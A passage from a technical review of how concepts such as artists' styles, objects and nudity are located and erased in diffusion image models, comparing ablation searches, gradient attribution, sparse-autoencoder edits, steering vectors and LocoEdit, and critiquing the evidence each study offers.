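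If Zarei and colleagues used the same images to select and score the winning window, that window has a small advantage, because the best of 28 noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck. A more serious problem is that they report no result for an average window. A drop of 0.0700 in the CSD score would be strong evidence for the ranking if six arbitrary blocks lowered the score by 0.020, but weak evidence if they lowered it by 0.060. The exhaustive search had already produced the numbers needed for this comparison.

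The speed-up also depends on whether one counts the images needed to check the answer. The ranking requires one set of images and the exhaustive search requires 28, but the exhaustive search has already checked its answer when it finishes. Checking the ranked blocks takes one more set, which reduces the speed-up from a factor of 28 to 14.

The ranking also doesn't show how many blocks (K) to choose. As Zarei and colleagues acknowledge, finding K still means generating images with different numbers of blocks changed and scoring them. Trying the seven even values from 2 to 14 would bring the total to eight sets of images, while an exhaustive search over the same window sizes would need 196, about 25 times as many. Zarei and colleagues suggest that the shape of the scores, such as how sharply they peak, might one day be used to choose K without this step.

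The test covers one model and one category, and the same study found that concepts in other categories can be much more or less concentrated. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) offers some support from outside diffusion. It studies models that build a picture at successively finer scales. An exhaustive search over layer-scale pairs found a region where fine-tuning lowered the target's CLIP score from 0.284 to 0.182, and attention-based localisation gave very similar results. This is encouraging but only weak evidence about FLUX, because these models work differently.

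Internal activations can also be an unreliable guide to location. *Finding DoRI* (2025) reported that very different activation patterns, in every type of U-Net layer, could lead a diffusion model to produce the same image memorised from its training data. The experiment used adversarial inputs, and memorised images differ from styles, but a ranking based on the tokens "Van Gogh" may likewise fail for a prompt that evokes his style without naming him.

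### Estimating the effect of every weight at once

*Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Nguyen, Phan and Doan, 2024) uses gradients instead of attention. Its method, CAD, estimates how setting each of the network's weights to zero individually would affect a concept, and it computes all these estimates together.

Suppose J(c, w) measures how strongly a model with weights w generates concept c. One could switch off random groups of weights many times and fit a linear model to the results. An earlier study that did this for image classifiers needed 100,000 data points to examine a single prediction, and with a diffusion model each data point would require generating images. Nguyen and colleagues replace this with a first-order approximation:

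$$J(c,w)-J(c,\tilde w)\approx\sum_{i\in R}w_i\,\frac{\partial J(c,w)}{\partial w_i}$$

Here w̃ is the set of weights with those in group R set to zero. The derivative is the rate at which J changes with weight i, and multiplying it by w_i estimates how much J would change if that weight were set to zero. One forward pass and one backward pass give the derivatives for every weight.

To erase a concept, they need a J that doesn't require generating a new image for every test. They use the difference between two noise estimates:

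$$J(c,w)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_0,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2$$

where c₀ is the empty prompt and the first estimate counts as fixed. A weight scores high if zeroing it would bring the estimate for "parachute" closer to the estimate for no prompt at all. The method does start by generating some images of the concept, to which it adds noise, so "one forward and one backward pass" understates the work. In total, an edit took about 66 seconds on an RTX A5000. The fine-tuning method ESD took more than an hour and a half. UCE took 9 seconds for an object but 386 seconds for an artist, because it needed extra computation to protect other styles.

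The approximation is most reliable for small changes. In 1,000 trials on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Nguyen and colleagues zeroed small random groups of weights, and the predicted changes in J correlated well with the actual ones. But random groups are an easy test. If J = min(1, w₁ + w₂) and both weights equal 1, both derivatives are zero, so the method predicts that zeroing both weights has no effect, but J actually falls from 1 to 0. Redundancy can therefore cause errors in this method, just as it does in single-block ablation.

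For each of ten kinds of object, Nguyen and colleagues zeroed the 0.1% of weights with the highest scores. A classifier's average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 1.8% on the erased object and from 78.2% to 71.2% on the other nine. With UCE, accuracy on the erased object was slightly higher, at 3.3%, but accuracy on the others was 78.9%. CAD's clearest success was with nudity in version 1.4, where detections fell from 798 to 43 with almost no change in the CLIP score on ordinary prompts. In version 2.1, detections fell only from 761 to 277.

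The results for objects come from feed-forward layers. In other kinds of layers, the same method did worse:

| Layers with weights set to zero | Accuracy on the erased object | Accuracy on other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| Self-attention | 5.3% | 58.0% |
| Cross-attention | 25.4% | 42.3% |
| Residual | 19.0% | 20.9% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that weights outside the feed-forward layers serve many concepts at once. Zeroing a cross-attention weight affects every prompt that uses it, but cross-attention may still suit other kinds of edits, such as prompt swaps, which leave the weights unchanged.

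They also conclude that knowledge is "localised", by which they mean that it depends on few weights, wherever those are in the network. CAD limits how many weights it removes from each row of each linear layer, which spreads the removals across the network by design. The experiments therefore show that a small share of the weights matters a great deal, but they don't show which block to edit.

A version for whole blocks would be easy to construct. In the gradual ablation x + s·f(x) described earlier, ∂J/∂s at s = 1 estimates the loss from switching the block off. A single backward pass would give this estimate for every block. Nguyen and colleagues write that their approach extends to layers and modules, but they tested only individual weights. The estimate would probably be less accurate for a block than for a weight, because removing a block is such a large change.

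### Some weights suppress a concept

CAD also finds weights that suppress a concept, which have negative scores. Nguyen and colleagues define J so that it rises as the model gets better at denoising five real photographs of an object. Zeroing the weights with the most negative scores made the object easier to generate. Accuracy rose from 7.2% to 27.6% for cassette players and from 69.0% to 98.2% for chain saws, while accuracy on the other objects fell by about three or four points. The same method raised the number of nudity detections from 798 to 991, so it could also help someone make a model less safe.

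This matters for block searches because a block can contain both kinds of weights. Suppose one group of weights in a block raises a style score by 40 points and another group lowers it by 35. Switching off the whole block would lower the score by only 5 points, so the block would look unimportant even though it contains weights that strongly affect the style.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to erase objects by multiplying the negative weights by a constant. A factor of 2 lowered average accuracy on the target to 3.5%, but a factor of 1.5 left it at 78.3%, no lower than before. If the effect were roughly linear, a factor of 1.5 would have lowered accuracy about half as much as a factor of 2. Either the classifier fails to detect a gradual change or the model responds very abruptly, and in both cases the effect of a small change is a poor predictor of the effect of a large one.

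### Gradients can show where two aims conflict

A layer-by-layer gradient probe can show where training for one purpose would damage another. Guo and Xu (2026), in *StitchEdit*, wanted to train an image editor without losing its ability to estimate depth. For each of the 60 blocks in Qwen-Image-Edit, a diffusion transformer, they compare the gradients of the two training objectives:

$$\rho(l)=\frac{\langle g_{edit}^{\,l},\,g_{depth}^{\,l}\rangle}{\lVert g_{edit}^{\,l}\rVert\,\lVert g_{depth}^{\,l}\rVert}$$

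In early blocks the value was close to 1, which means that a training step for editing also helps with depth estimation. In late blocks it was negative, which means that the step makes depth estimation worse. Guo and Xu therefore trained the blocks up to 20 at full strength, trained later blocks progressively more weakly, and removed their added depth weights from block 45 onwards. The measurement used 1,000 image pairs and took about 30 minutes on one H100 graphics card.

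The score for preserving depth was 0.92 with this schedule and 0.80 when all blocks were trained equally. But a fixed schedule that trained later blocks less, without any measurement, scored 0.90. Most of the benefit came from favouring early blocks, and the probe added little. Each result comes from a single run, so the difference between 0.90 and 0.92 may not be reliable.

In erasure, the probe could compare the gradient for removing Van Gogh with the gradient for preserving other painters, so that edits can avoid the blocks where the two conflict. This would show where an edit is likely to do the least harm, but the probe doesn't locate the concept, which may also depend on other blocks. The nearest existing method may be RAZOR, which ranks modules of the text encoder using gradients from concepts to forget and concepts to keep, according to *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models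 via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026).

### The methods side by side

In the table, B is the number of blocks or layers, and a set of images means one image for every combination of prompt and seed.

| Method | Work needed | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-block ablation | B + 1 sets of images | how much of the concept disappears without the block | blocks that can replace each other |
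| Prompt swap in windows of m layers | B − m + 1 sets, plus a baseline | where the concept's text has an effect | layers far apart, and blocks that continue an existing style |
| Attention contribution | one set for the ranking, plus one for each K tested | the size of what the concept's tokens add | whether later blocks use the addition |
| CAD | some images of the concept, then forward and backward passes | the estimated effect of zeroing each weight | redundancy, large changes, and which block to edit |
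| Gradient probe | forward and backward passes for two objectives | whether two training aims conflict at a block | where the concept comes from |

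## How much does an edit change when it is moved to another block?

The most direct test is to make the same edit at every block and compare the results. Basu and colleagues did this for the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, where the edit worked at the first self-attention layer and failed at the other eleven. For the denoising network, no published study appears to erase one concept at each block in turn and give the scores. The closest substitute is an image-editing experiment that compares groups of layers. Developers of erasure methods mostly report results only for the blocks they chose.

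### Groups of layers in a 60-block transformer

Li and Ye (2026), in *AttnRouter*, worked with Qwen-Image-Edit, which changes an existing picture according to a written instruction. The model puts the tokens of the new, still noisy picture and those of the source picture into one sequence. Li and Ye mix some of the source into the new picture, so that the parts the instruction doesn't mention stay the same. In the chosen layers, they replace the attention keys of the new picture with

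$$K'_{new}=\alpha K_{source}+(1-\alpha)K_{new}$$

and do the same for the values. The number α sets the strength.

They tested this on 100 instructions. CLIP-T measures how well the edited picture matches the instruction, DINO-I measures how closely it resembles the source picture, and the combined score is the average of the two. The table gives the results for α = 0.3. Layer ranges exclude their upper end, so 0–15 means layers 0 to 14.

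| Layers with mixing | CLIP-T | DINO-I | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2193 | 0.5565 | 0.3879 |
| 0–15 | 0.2231 | 0.7539 | 0.4885 |
| 15–30 | 0.2190 | 0.5653 | 0.3921 |
| 30–45 | 0.2203 | 0.5852 | 0.4028 |
| 45–60 | 0.2036 | 0.8109 | 0.5073 |

Li and Ye leave layers 15–30 out of their main comparison of layers, but they did test them, in a separate experiment on strength.

Layers 45–60 have the highest combined score and layers 0–15 the second highest, but when Li and Ye looked at the pictures, they found that both settings had nearly copied the source and ignored the instruction. An unedited copy of the source would have a DINO-I of 1, so even with a CLIP-T of only 0.20, its combined score would be 0.60, higher than anything in the table.

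The average is a poor combined score because DINO-I varies much more than CLIP-T. DINO-I differs by 0.254 between the lowest and highest rows and CLIP-T by only 0.020, so the average is roughly half of DINO-I plus a constant.

In Li and Ye's results, layers 0–15 raised both scores by more than layers 30–45 did, although they write that only layers 30–45 moved both in the right direction. The case against layers 0–15 depends on looking at the pictures. CLIP-T may not have reflected the failure because it compares the picture with the instruction. If the instruction is to remove a dog, a picture that still contains the dog could easily match those words better than one without it, and 17 of the 100 instructions were to remove something.

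The benefit of layers 30–45 is also almost entirely in DINO-I. CLIP-T rose by 0.0010 there, and Li and Ye consider even a change of 0.0025 within the measure's noise.

The experiment on strength is more useful for choosing a place, because it covers two groups of layers at three strengths:

| α | Combined, 15–30 | Combined, 30–45 | DINO-I, 15–30 | DINO-I, 30–45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3921 | 0.4028 | 0.5653 | 0.5852 |
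| 0.5 | 0.3893 | 0.3972 | 0.5580 | 0.5726 |
| 0.7 | 0.3835 | 0.3333 | 0.5464 | 0.4383 |

Layers 30–45 do better than the other group at α = 0.3 and 0.5 but much worse at 0.7, so testing only at 0.7 would reverse the ranking.

Li and Ye report only α = 0.3 for layers 0–15 and 45–60. A result that copies the source suggests that the mixing was too strong for those layers, so a lower value such as 0.05 might have produced usable edits. It might not have, though, because in layers 30–45 adding more of the source eventually made the result resemble the source less. A test at one strength isn't enough to establish the claim that the outer layers can't support editing.

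Li and Ye suggest that the two pictures' keys are similar in the outer layers and differ most in layers 30–45, so mixing would have the most effect in those middle layers. They present this as a conceptual sketch, and it is hard to reconcile with the results, because mixing in the outer layers changed the output far more.

Moving this edit made a very large difference at a fixed strength. We don't know how much of that difference would remain after tuning the strength for each group. The edit also adds information from a source picture, while erasure removes a concept, so the layers that work well for one may not work well for the other.

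### SAeUron at its two blocks

For erasure, the natural place to look is SAeUron, which removes styles at up.1.2 and objects at up.1.1, the modules that Cywiński and Deja selected by ablation. Its scores on UnlearnCanvas are:

| | Styles, at up.1.2 | Objects, at up.1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning accuracy (UA) | 96.76% | 84.23% |
| In-domain retention (IRA) | 98.70% | 90.05% |
| Cross-domain retention (CRA) | 98.10% | 76.78% |
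| Average of the three | 97.85% | 83.69% |
| Strength (γ) | −1 for every style | −1 to −30 |
| Features changed per step | 1 | 1.9 on average |

These scores don't establish that up.1.2 is the better block to edit, because the concepts changed along with the block, and objects may simply be harder to erase. Cywiński and Deja list nine other methods, none of which uses these two autoencoders. Five of them also score higher on styles than on objects, and the other four score slightly higher on objects. The fine-tuning method ESD, one of the five, averages 91.17% on styles and 64.05% on objects. A 14-point gap is therefore well within the range seen without any change of block.

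The autoencoders also differ, and not only in training time. The one for up.1.1 has some features that never activate, while the one for up.1.2 has none. They leave 18.1% (up.1.1) and 19.8% (up.1.2) of the variance in the activations unexplained. To protect the rest of the picture, SAeUron adds the unexplained part of the activations back unchanged after the edit, so any trace of the concept in that part survives. Resolution can't explain the gap, because it is the same at both modules.

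The strengths are also less comparable than they look. SAeUron changes the value f of a selected feature to

$$f'=\gamma\,\mu\,f$$

where μ is the feature's average value on images that contain the concept. If μ is 0.1, a γ of −30 multiplies the feature by −3. If μ is 3, a γ of −1 does exactly the same. So −30 isn't necessarily 30 times as strong as −1.

The chosen strength also varies widely between objects. Cywiński and Deja settled on −1 for flames, jellyfish, towers and waterfalls, and on −30 for cats, frogs, fishes and architecture, all at up.1.1. Because the block is the same, this range must come from the concepts and their features. It shows that comparing two blocks at a single strength would be misleading.

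The average of UA, IRA and CRA has a milder form of the problem with Li and Ye's combined score, because two of its three parts are high for an unedited model. If the classifiers recognise about 98.5% of an unedited model's images, which is close to the best retention scores in the comparison, that model has a UA of 1.5% and an average of about 66%. ESD's average on objects is lower, at 64.05%, even though ESD removes the target object 92% of the time. It is more informative to describe SAeUron's 83.69% as about 18 points above the unedited model than to give the raw average alone.

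Erasing styles at up.1.1 and objects at up.1.2 would separate the effect of the block from that of the concepts. Cywiński and Deja do not report scores for this swap. They trained both autoencoders on the same prompts, which combine every object with every style, so the swap would require selecting features and tuning strengths again, but no new training.

### One block out of four in SDXL-Turbo

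*Concept Acupuncturist* comes closer to a comparison of blocks, because it considers four modules of SDXL-Turbo for every concept. These are the modules whose roles Surkov and colleagues described. For each feature, the method computes

$$S=r_{with}-r_{without}$$

where r is the feature's average value divided by the sum of the averages of all features in its block, first on prompts with the concept and then on prompts without it. The block that contains the single highest-scoring feature wins.

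Nudity was located in down.2.1, the composition block, where suppressing one feature removed it. Van Gogh was located in a different block from nudity, while church and parachute were in the same block. Suppressing any one of the five most active features for church wasn't enough to remove it.

The main experiments erase each concept only at the winning block, so they can't show how much worse erasing it at the other three would have been. The score measures how strongly a feature is associated with the concept, and editing the most strongly associated feature isn't guaranteed to work best. Each feature's value is also divided by the total for its block, so a block with little other activity could win partly because its features all get larger shares.

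The method's intervention strength varies between concepts, as SAeUron's does. The top feature's multiplier is −8 for nudity, −7 for Van Gogh, −9 for church and −5 for parachute. At −7, erasing Van Gogh could also alter the main subject of the picture, and the paper recommends −5 or −6 in practice.

One result concerns location indirectly. Nudity and Van Gogh are in different blocks, and putting both edited blocks into the same model left each erasure as effective as before, at 98% and 93%. Church and parachute are in the same block. When the researchers erased church and then trained the block again to erase parachute, the success rate for erasing church fell from 80% to 64%. FID, which compares images of other content before and after the edit, got worse in both cases. Edits in separate blocks plausibly interfere less with each other, but this comparison has only one pair of concepts on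 each side, and the same-block pair also required training the same weights twice.

### Why the same strength has a different effect elsewhere

One reason the same edit can have different effects at different layers is that the activations differ in size. Suppose the concept contributes 2 to the representation at one layer and 20 at another. Subtracting 2 removes the concept completely from the first layer but only a tenth of it from the second.

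Steering methods often act at many layers at once, so they have to deal with how an edit changes from one layer to another. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu et al., 2025) generates images from pairs of prompts such as "A picture of a man, baroque style" and "A picture of a man". At every cross-attention layer and denoising step, it averages the layer's output over all image positions and subtracts the average without the concept from the average with it. The scaled difference is the steering vector s, a direction that represents the concept at that layer and step.

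The simplest edit subtracts a fixed multiple of s from the layer's output c. Gaintseva and colleagues instead estimate how much of the concept each position contains and subtract in proportion:

$$c'=c-\beta\,\max(\langle s,c\rangle,0)\,s$$

If s has length 1, then ⟨s, c⟩ is the size of c's component in the direction of the concept. Setting β to 1 removes that component at any layer, whether its size is 2 or 20, and leaves positions without the concept unchanged. The paper's scaling formula divides by the squared length of the vector. This must be a slip, or the implementation differs, because s has length 1 only if the vector is divided by its plain length. With the squared length, the effect of β would again vary from layer to layer.

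Gaintseva and colleagues steer every cross-attention layer, so their main results don't compare locations. *EquiSteer* (2026) builds on the same layer-by-layer vectors to reduce social bias in generated images. A sweep over layers would be easy with either method, since one set of images supplies a vector for every layer.

They report that at layer 15 of SDXL, in the first denoising step, the component for Snoopy was high at the positions where Snoopy later appeared, and low everywhere when the prompt asked for Pikachu or a dog. LocoGen's window for objects in SDXL also starts at layer 15, though the two papers may number the layers differently. The Snoopy result measures what the layer contains, not what an edit there would change, and no other layer is shown for comparison.

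Removing the same proportion at two layers still doesn't make the edits equivalent, because one layer may supply most of the concept and the other very little. The effect also depends on grid size. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, one position in the middle block corresponds to a square of 64 × 64 pixels in the final picture, while one position at the finest level corresponds to 8 × 8 pixels. An edit in the middle block can therefore suppress a whole object but cannot single out a thin brushstroke inside one of its squares. Diffusion transformers keep the same number of image tokens throughout, so grid size matters mostly in U-Nets.

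The rest of the network can also restore the concept. After an edit at down.0.0, the first cross-attention layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, fifteen more cross-attention layers receive the original prompt, which still contains the concept. Seven layers remain after up.1.1, and six after up.1.2. An edit in the middle block also doesn't change the information that passes through the skip connections.

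This seems to favour late blocks, though probably not the last few layers. By then, earlier layers have already produced most of that step's estimate, and an edit may change little except texture. To test whether later layers rebuild the concept, a researcher could make the edit at one layer and measure ⟨s, c⟩ at each later layer. If the value drops and then climbs back, later layers are restoring the concept.

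### Comparing blocks fairly

A fair test would hold the model, concepts, prompts, seeds and type of edit constant. It would prepare the edit separately for each block, with the same data and amount of training, because a feature or direction from one block has no meaning at another. It would also try a range of strengths at each block, from too weak to change the image to strong enough to ruin it.

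An invented example shows why the range is necessary:

| Strength | Removed at P | Retained at P | Removed at Q | Retained at Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 98% | 90% | 88% |
| 2 | 80% | 97% | 96% | 75% |
| 4 | 91% | 95% | 99% | 52% |

Block P is a better place to edit than block Q, but it needs a stronger edit. At strength 4, editing P removes 91% of the concept and retains 95% of everything else, while editing Q retains only 88% at about the same level of removal. Comparing the two blocks only at strength 1 would favor Q, because removal is 90% there and 60% at P, and Q's average of removal and retention is also higher.

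Such results are clearest as a curve for each block, with removal on one axis and retention on the other. If P's curve lies above Q's everywhere, P is better for any purpose. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much removal the task requires. Someone removing nudity from a public service would probably accept more damage than someone removing one painter's style.

Results at a single strength can be very misleading, as the tests of SAeUron in *Concept Acupuncturist* illustrate. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAeUron removed the four concepts in 97.40% of images, compared with 95.40% for the paper's own method. But SAeUron's FID was 266.78, while the other method's was 82.29. On SDXL, SAeUron removed the concepts in only 42.10% of images, with an FID of 47.38. The strength was probably much too high for the first model and too low for the second, so neither result is good evidence of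 how well SAeUron could do with proper tuning.

The sweep covers 16 blocks and eight strengths, and the best of its 128 noisy scores is partly luck, so the final scores should come from new prompts and seeds. It would also help to repeat the edit with a random direction of the same size. If the random edit removes the concept almost as well, the block is just easily disrupted by edits of that size.

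The whole sweep is practical with steering vectors. At 100 images with the concept and 100 without it per setting, it requires 25,600 images per concept. That takes about a day and a half on one graphics card, at the five seconds per image assumed earlier. Autoencoders would add weeks of training, based on the estimate for 16 modules.

### The denoising step as a second coordinate

A block runs again at every denoising step, so the place of an edit is really a block and a range of steps. Li and Ye tested this by mixing the source into layers 30–45 during only part of the process, with α = 0.3:

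| Steps with mixing | Combined score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3879 | |
| 0–7 | 0.4022 | 0.0143 |
| 7–14 | 0.3885 | 0.0006 |
| 14–21 | 0.3884 | 0.0005 |
| 21–28 | 0.3886 | 0.0007 |
| all 28 | 0.4028 | 0.0149 |

The first seven steps account for 96% of the full gain (Li and Ye give 99%, but that doesn't match their figures). The same edit at the same layers has almost no effect if it starts at step 7. The combined score mostly reflects DINO-I, which may respond more to layout than to fine texture, so the test could understate what late steps do. The test also doesn't show whether layers 0–15 or 45–60 would behave better if the mixing were limited to certain steps.

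Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, studied timing for a much wider range of concepts. They start with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person" and switch to "a realistic photo of an old person" at step t. A model that answers questions about images then checks whether the person looks old. Over N images, the success of insertion is

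$$\mathrm{CIS}(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{concept visible in image } i \text{ after a switch at } t\big]$$

The experiment covered about 800 combinations of concept and context in five models, including SDXL, PixArt-α and FLUX. Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to enter early. Age and gender could usually enter as late as the middle of the process, and accessories somewhat later. On a scale from 1 at the start of denoising to 0 at the end, inserting an accessory in SDXL still worked half the time at 0.41. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the same point came at 0.53. Concepts generally had to enter earlier in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 than in the other models.

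The timing also depends on context. In a living room, a cat could enter at a later step than a horse, presumably because the half-finished picture already suits a cat. This makes it harder to find one best step for a concept.

Sammani and colleagues also used the switch as an editing method, which gives a real example of the curve described above. They compared the edited picture with the original and with the new prompt, using CLIP. Each row is a switch at the point where insertion succeeds with the given probability, so a higher probability means an earlier switch:

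| Success rate at the switch | Similarity to the original | Match with the new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9343 | 0.2125 |
| 50% | 0.8885 | 0.2236 |
| 70% | 0.8353 | 0.2341 |
| 90% | 0.7679 | 0.2449 |

Starting an edit earlier makes it stronger and preserves less of the original. A comparison of blocks would therefore be unfair if one edit started earlier than another, just as it would be if the edits had unequal strengths.

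These results are about adding a concept, whereas erasure requires removing one. Sammani and colleagues also tested removal, by switching from a prompt with the concept to one without it, but found the measure less stable and harder to interpret, and relied on insertion for their main analysis. The time after which a style can no longer be added is probably a rough guide to when it becomes hard to remove by changing the prompt. It is a poor guide for edits to activations, because they can act on a style that is already in the picture.

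Sammani and colleagues report that style is fixed early, yet styles became recognisable in SAeUron's autoencoder features later than objects did. The two studies used different models and different styles, with Sammani and colleagues including broad types such as sketch and painting. Both findings could also be true of one model, because the early steps may commit it to a sketch before the features at up.1.2 make that easy to recognise. In that case, the best time to change the prompt would be earlier than the best time to edit that block.

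An edit can also lose force when the process has more steps. The edited weights from *Concept Acupuncturist* were the product of training on one-step generation, and the researchers tested them with both one step and four. The table shows how often a classifier still recognised the concept:

| Concept | One step, before | One step, after | Four steps, before | Four steps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
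| Nudity | 92.6% | 5.8% | 88.4% | 2.4% |
| Van Gogh | 42.3% | 4.1% | 92.3% | 37.5% |
| Church | 98.4% | 15.6% | 99.2% | 29.6% |
| Parachute | 98.4% | 54.4% | 98.0% | 54.0% |

For Van Gogh, the edit cut the recognition rate by 90% with one step and by 59% with four. The effect weakened less for church and did not weaken for nudity or parachute. The three extra steps may have let the other blocks rebuild the style, or the edited block may have worked less well on partly denoised images, which were not in its training. Editing the same block separately at each of the four steps would help distinguish these explanations.

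## Is the block that a search finds the best place to edit?

Researchers who search for a block and then edit it infer that, because the concept depends on this block, changing the block is the best way to change the concept. This inference treats three properties as one, though they may belong to different blocks. A block is necessary for Van Gogh's style if the style disappears without it, which is roughly what ablation and prompt swaps test. It is sufficient if restoring it alone brings the style back, as in causal tracing. It is the best place to edit if editing it removes the style with less damage to everything else than the same kind of edit elsewhere.

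With invented numbers, each property can pick out a different block:

| Block | Concept lost without it | Concept regained by restoring only this block | Retention after an edit that removes 90% of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 80% | 10% | 70% |
| H | 15% | 75% | 82% |
| J | 40% | 20% | 95% |

An ablation search would find G and causal tracing would find H, but J is the best block to edit. This could happen if G processes dozens of styles, so that any change there affects all of them, while J processes Van Gogh's style more separately from the others.

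In symbols, let A(b, s) be the share of the concept that an edit of strength s removes at block b, and R(b, s) the retention. If the task requires removing at least a share a, the best block is

$$b_{edit}=\arg\max_b\ \max_{s:\,A(b,s)\ge a} R(b,s)$$

A plain ablation search maximises the loss L_c(b) instead. That loss has no term for retention and does not depend on the type of edit, so the two formulas may give different blocks. Editing a single layer may also not be enough if several layers are each sufficient to produce the concept. Causal tracing found many layers in Stable Diffusion 2.1 that could each restore an object on their own, and Basu and colleagues concluded that an editor would have to change all of them.

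### LocoEdit turns the prompt swap into a permanent edit

Basu and colleagues put the inference to work with LocoEdit, which rewrites the key and value matrices at the layers that LocoGen selects. To remove Van Gogh's style, it works like this:

1. Write N prompts in his style, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", and a neutral version of each, such as "a house in the style of a painting".
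2. Encode all the prompts, and keep only the vector for the last token of the subject, which here is the end of "Van Gogh" or "a painting".
3. Stack these vectors as the rows of two matrices, X for the original prompts and X′ for the neutral ones.
4. At each selected layer, compute a new key matrix that turns the original vectors into approximately the keys that the neutral vectors used to produce.
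5. Do the same for the value matrix.

If Ŵ is the old matrix, the new matrix W minimises

$$\lVert XW-X'\hat W\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-\hat W\rVert^2$$

The first term redirects the concept, and the second keeps W close to Ŵ. Basu and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for every model. The solution needs no training, and with Ŵ factored out it is

$$W=M\hat W,\qquad M=(X^TX+\lambda I)^{-1}(X^TX'+\lambda I)$$

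M depends only on the prompt vectors and λ, so it is the same for keys and values and at every layer. An edited layer turns a prompt vector x into xMŴ, which is what the unedited layer would have computed from xM. LocoEdit is therefore a permanent, approximate prompt swap. The selected layers behave as if every prompt vector had first been multiplied by M, while the other layers receive the prompt unchanged. Since the search and the edit do almost the same thing at the same layers, this is about as favourable a case as one could construct for inferring the best place to edit from the search.

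The formula also shows where side effects come from. With a single pair of vectors x and x′, any other token vector u becomes

$$uM=u+\frac{u\cdot x}{\lVert x\rVert^2+\lambda}\,(x'-x)$$

The formula shifts a token vector in proportion to its overlap with x, so a vector at right angles to x doesn't change. It has no term to protect other painters. UCE solves nearly the same problem but adds a term for concepts to preserve (Novello and Tonello, 2026, *Empty Space*). UCE applies its formula to all the cross-attention layers.

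LocoEdit's only other protection is that it changes few layers. According to Novello and Tonello, the key and value matrices have 19 million weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in SDXL. The two layers in LocoGen's style window for version 1.5 hold about 3.9 million of those weights, or a fifth. The three in SDXL hold 15.7 million, less than 5%. An edit of all layers therefore changes far more weights, so any comparison with LocoEdit is also a comparison of edit size.

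### Better than editing everything, on thin evidence

LocoEdit lowered the CLIP scores for styles and objects and raised them for updated facts in four models: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, OpenJourney and SDXL. Style scores fell most in version 1.5 and OpenJourney. People also rated LocoGen's prompt swap most effective in these two models, giving it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 58% and 62% of ratings, compared with 43% for version 2.1 and 50% for SDXL. So the edit worked better where the search had found a stronger effect. This is only modest evidence that the block a search finds is the best place to edit, because there are only four models, the ratings also cover objects and facts, and the edit closely imitates the swap.

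Basu and colleagues also compared LocoEdit with their earlier formula-based edit to the first self-attention layer of the text encoder. They generated images from 320 unrelated prompts, which placed 80 everyday objects in four locations, and measured how well the images still matched the text:

| Edit | CLIP score after removing a style | CLIP score after removing an object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.04 | 30.04 |
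| First layer of the text encoder | 29.61 | 29.32 |
| LocoEdit | 29.99 | 29.40 |

For styles, LocoEdit lost 0.05 points and the text encoder edit lost 0.43. Basu and colleagues describe the two as comparable at removing the style, so LocoEdit has a real advantage here. For objects, the gap is only 0.08, and LocoEdit removed them slightly less well, so it may have preserved more simply because it changed less. But both edits were made at places found by a localisation search, so the table can't show whether a located place is better than an arbitrary one.

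The most important comparison is with editing all the cross-attention layers. Basu and colleagues write that the localised edit is better, but they support this with a single figure of example images. In it, editing all the layers produces the wrong picture for some prompts about objects and facts. They give no scores for this comparison and no examples of styles. They also chose λ for its editing results, presumably at the located layers, and an edit to all 16 layers might need a gentler setting.

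Even if the localised edit is better, the reason may have little to do with location. Basu and colleagues do not report an edit to two randomly chosen layers. If that edit worked as well as editing layers 8 and 9, the benefit would come from leaving most of the network unchanged. This control would have been easy to add because M is the same at every layer, so after computing it once, they would only have had to apply it to other layers and generate the images.

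The most direct support for the inference still comes from the text encoder, where the formula-based edit worked only at the layer that causal tracing had identified.

### Fine-tuning five blocks of PixArt-α

Zarei and colleagues tested the inference in a case where the search and the edit have less in common. For the 30 artists whose styles PixArt-α reproduces best, they fine-tuned only the five blocks with the highest attention contribution, using "a painting" as the anchor. They compared the results with fine-tuning all 28 blocks.

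After 200 training steps, both versions had removed the target styles about equally well. Fine-tuning five blocks did less damage to other artists' styles and to images of "a painting", and produced a better FID. It was also 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory. The erasure and retention results appear only as plots, so the size of the retention advantage is harder to judge than the reductions in training time and memory.

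The savings are almost no evidence about location, because training any five blocks avoids computing weight gradients for the other 23 and storing the optimiser's data for them. The choice of blocks affects speed mainly through the earliest one, since the backward pass can stop there.

The result showing better retention has the same problem as LocoEdit's, because Zarei and colleagues compare five located blocks with all 28, but not with five random blocks or the five lowest-ranked. Training fewer weights usually changes a model less, wherever they are. The two versions may also have been at different stages of erasure after 200 steps. If full fine-tuning had removed a style by step 120, the remaining 80 steps would have added damage for little benefit. Comparing retention at equal erasure would be fairer than at equal numbers of steps.

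Zarei and colleagues' experiment on personalisation follows the same pattern. Personalisation teaches the model a new subject, such as someone's dog, from three to five photographs. They located the blocks for the general class, "dog", and fine-tuned nine of the model's 28 blocks. The resulting model followed prompts and preserved other breeds better than a fully fine-tuned one. However, a model can easily overfit to five photographs, and training fewer weights is a common way to limit that, so fine-tuning nine random blocks might have helped too.

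Removing Van Gogh's style by prompt swap typically took about 12 blocks, but the example images show it gone after fine-tuning just five. This counts against a simple reading of these results, because changing five blocks should not have been enough if the style depends on about 12.

The likely explanation is that training can make a block counteract a style, while withholding text from the block only removes what it adds. Suppose the five blocks add 4 units of Van Gogh's style and the rest of the network adds 6. Giving the five blocks a neutral prompt removes their 4 units and leaves 6. Training can make the same five blocks subtract 6 units, which cancels what the rest of the network adds. The trained weights would then resemble the suppressing weights that gradient methods have found, except that training creates the suppression.

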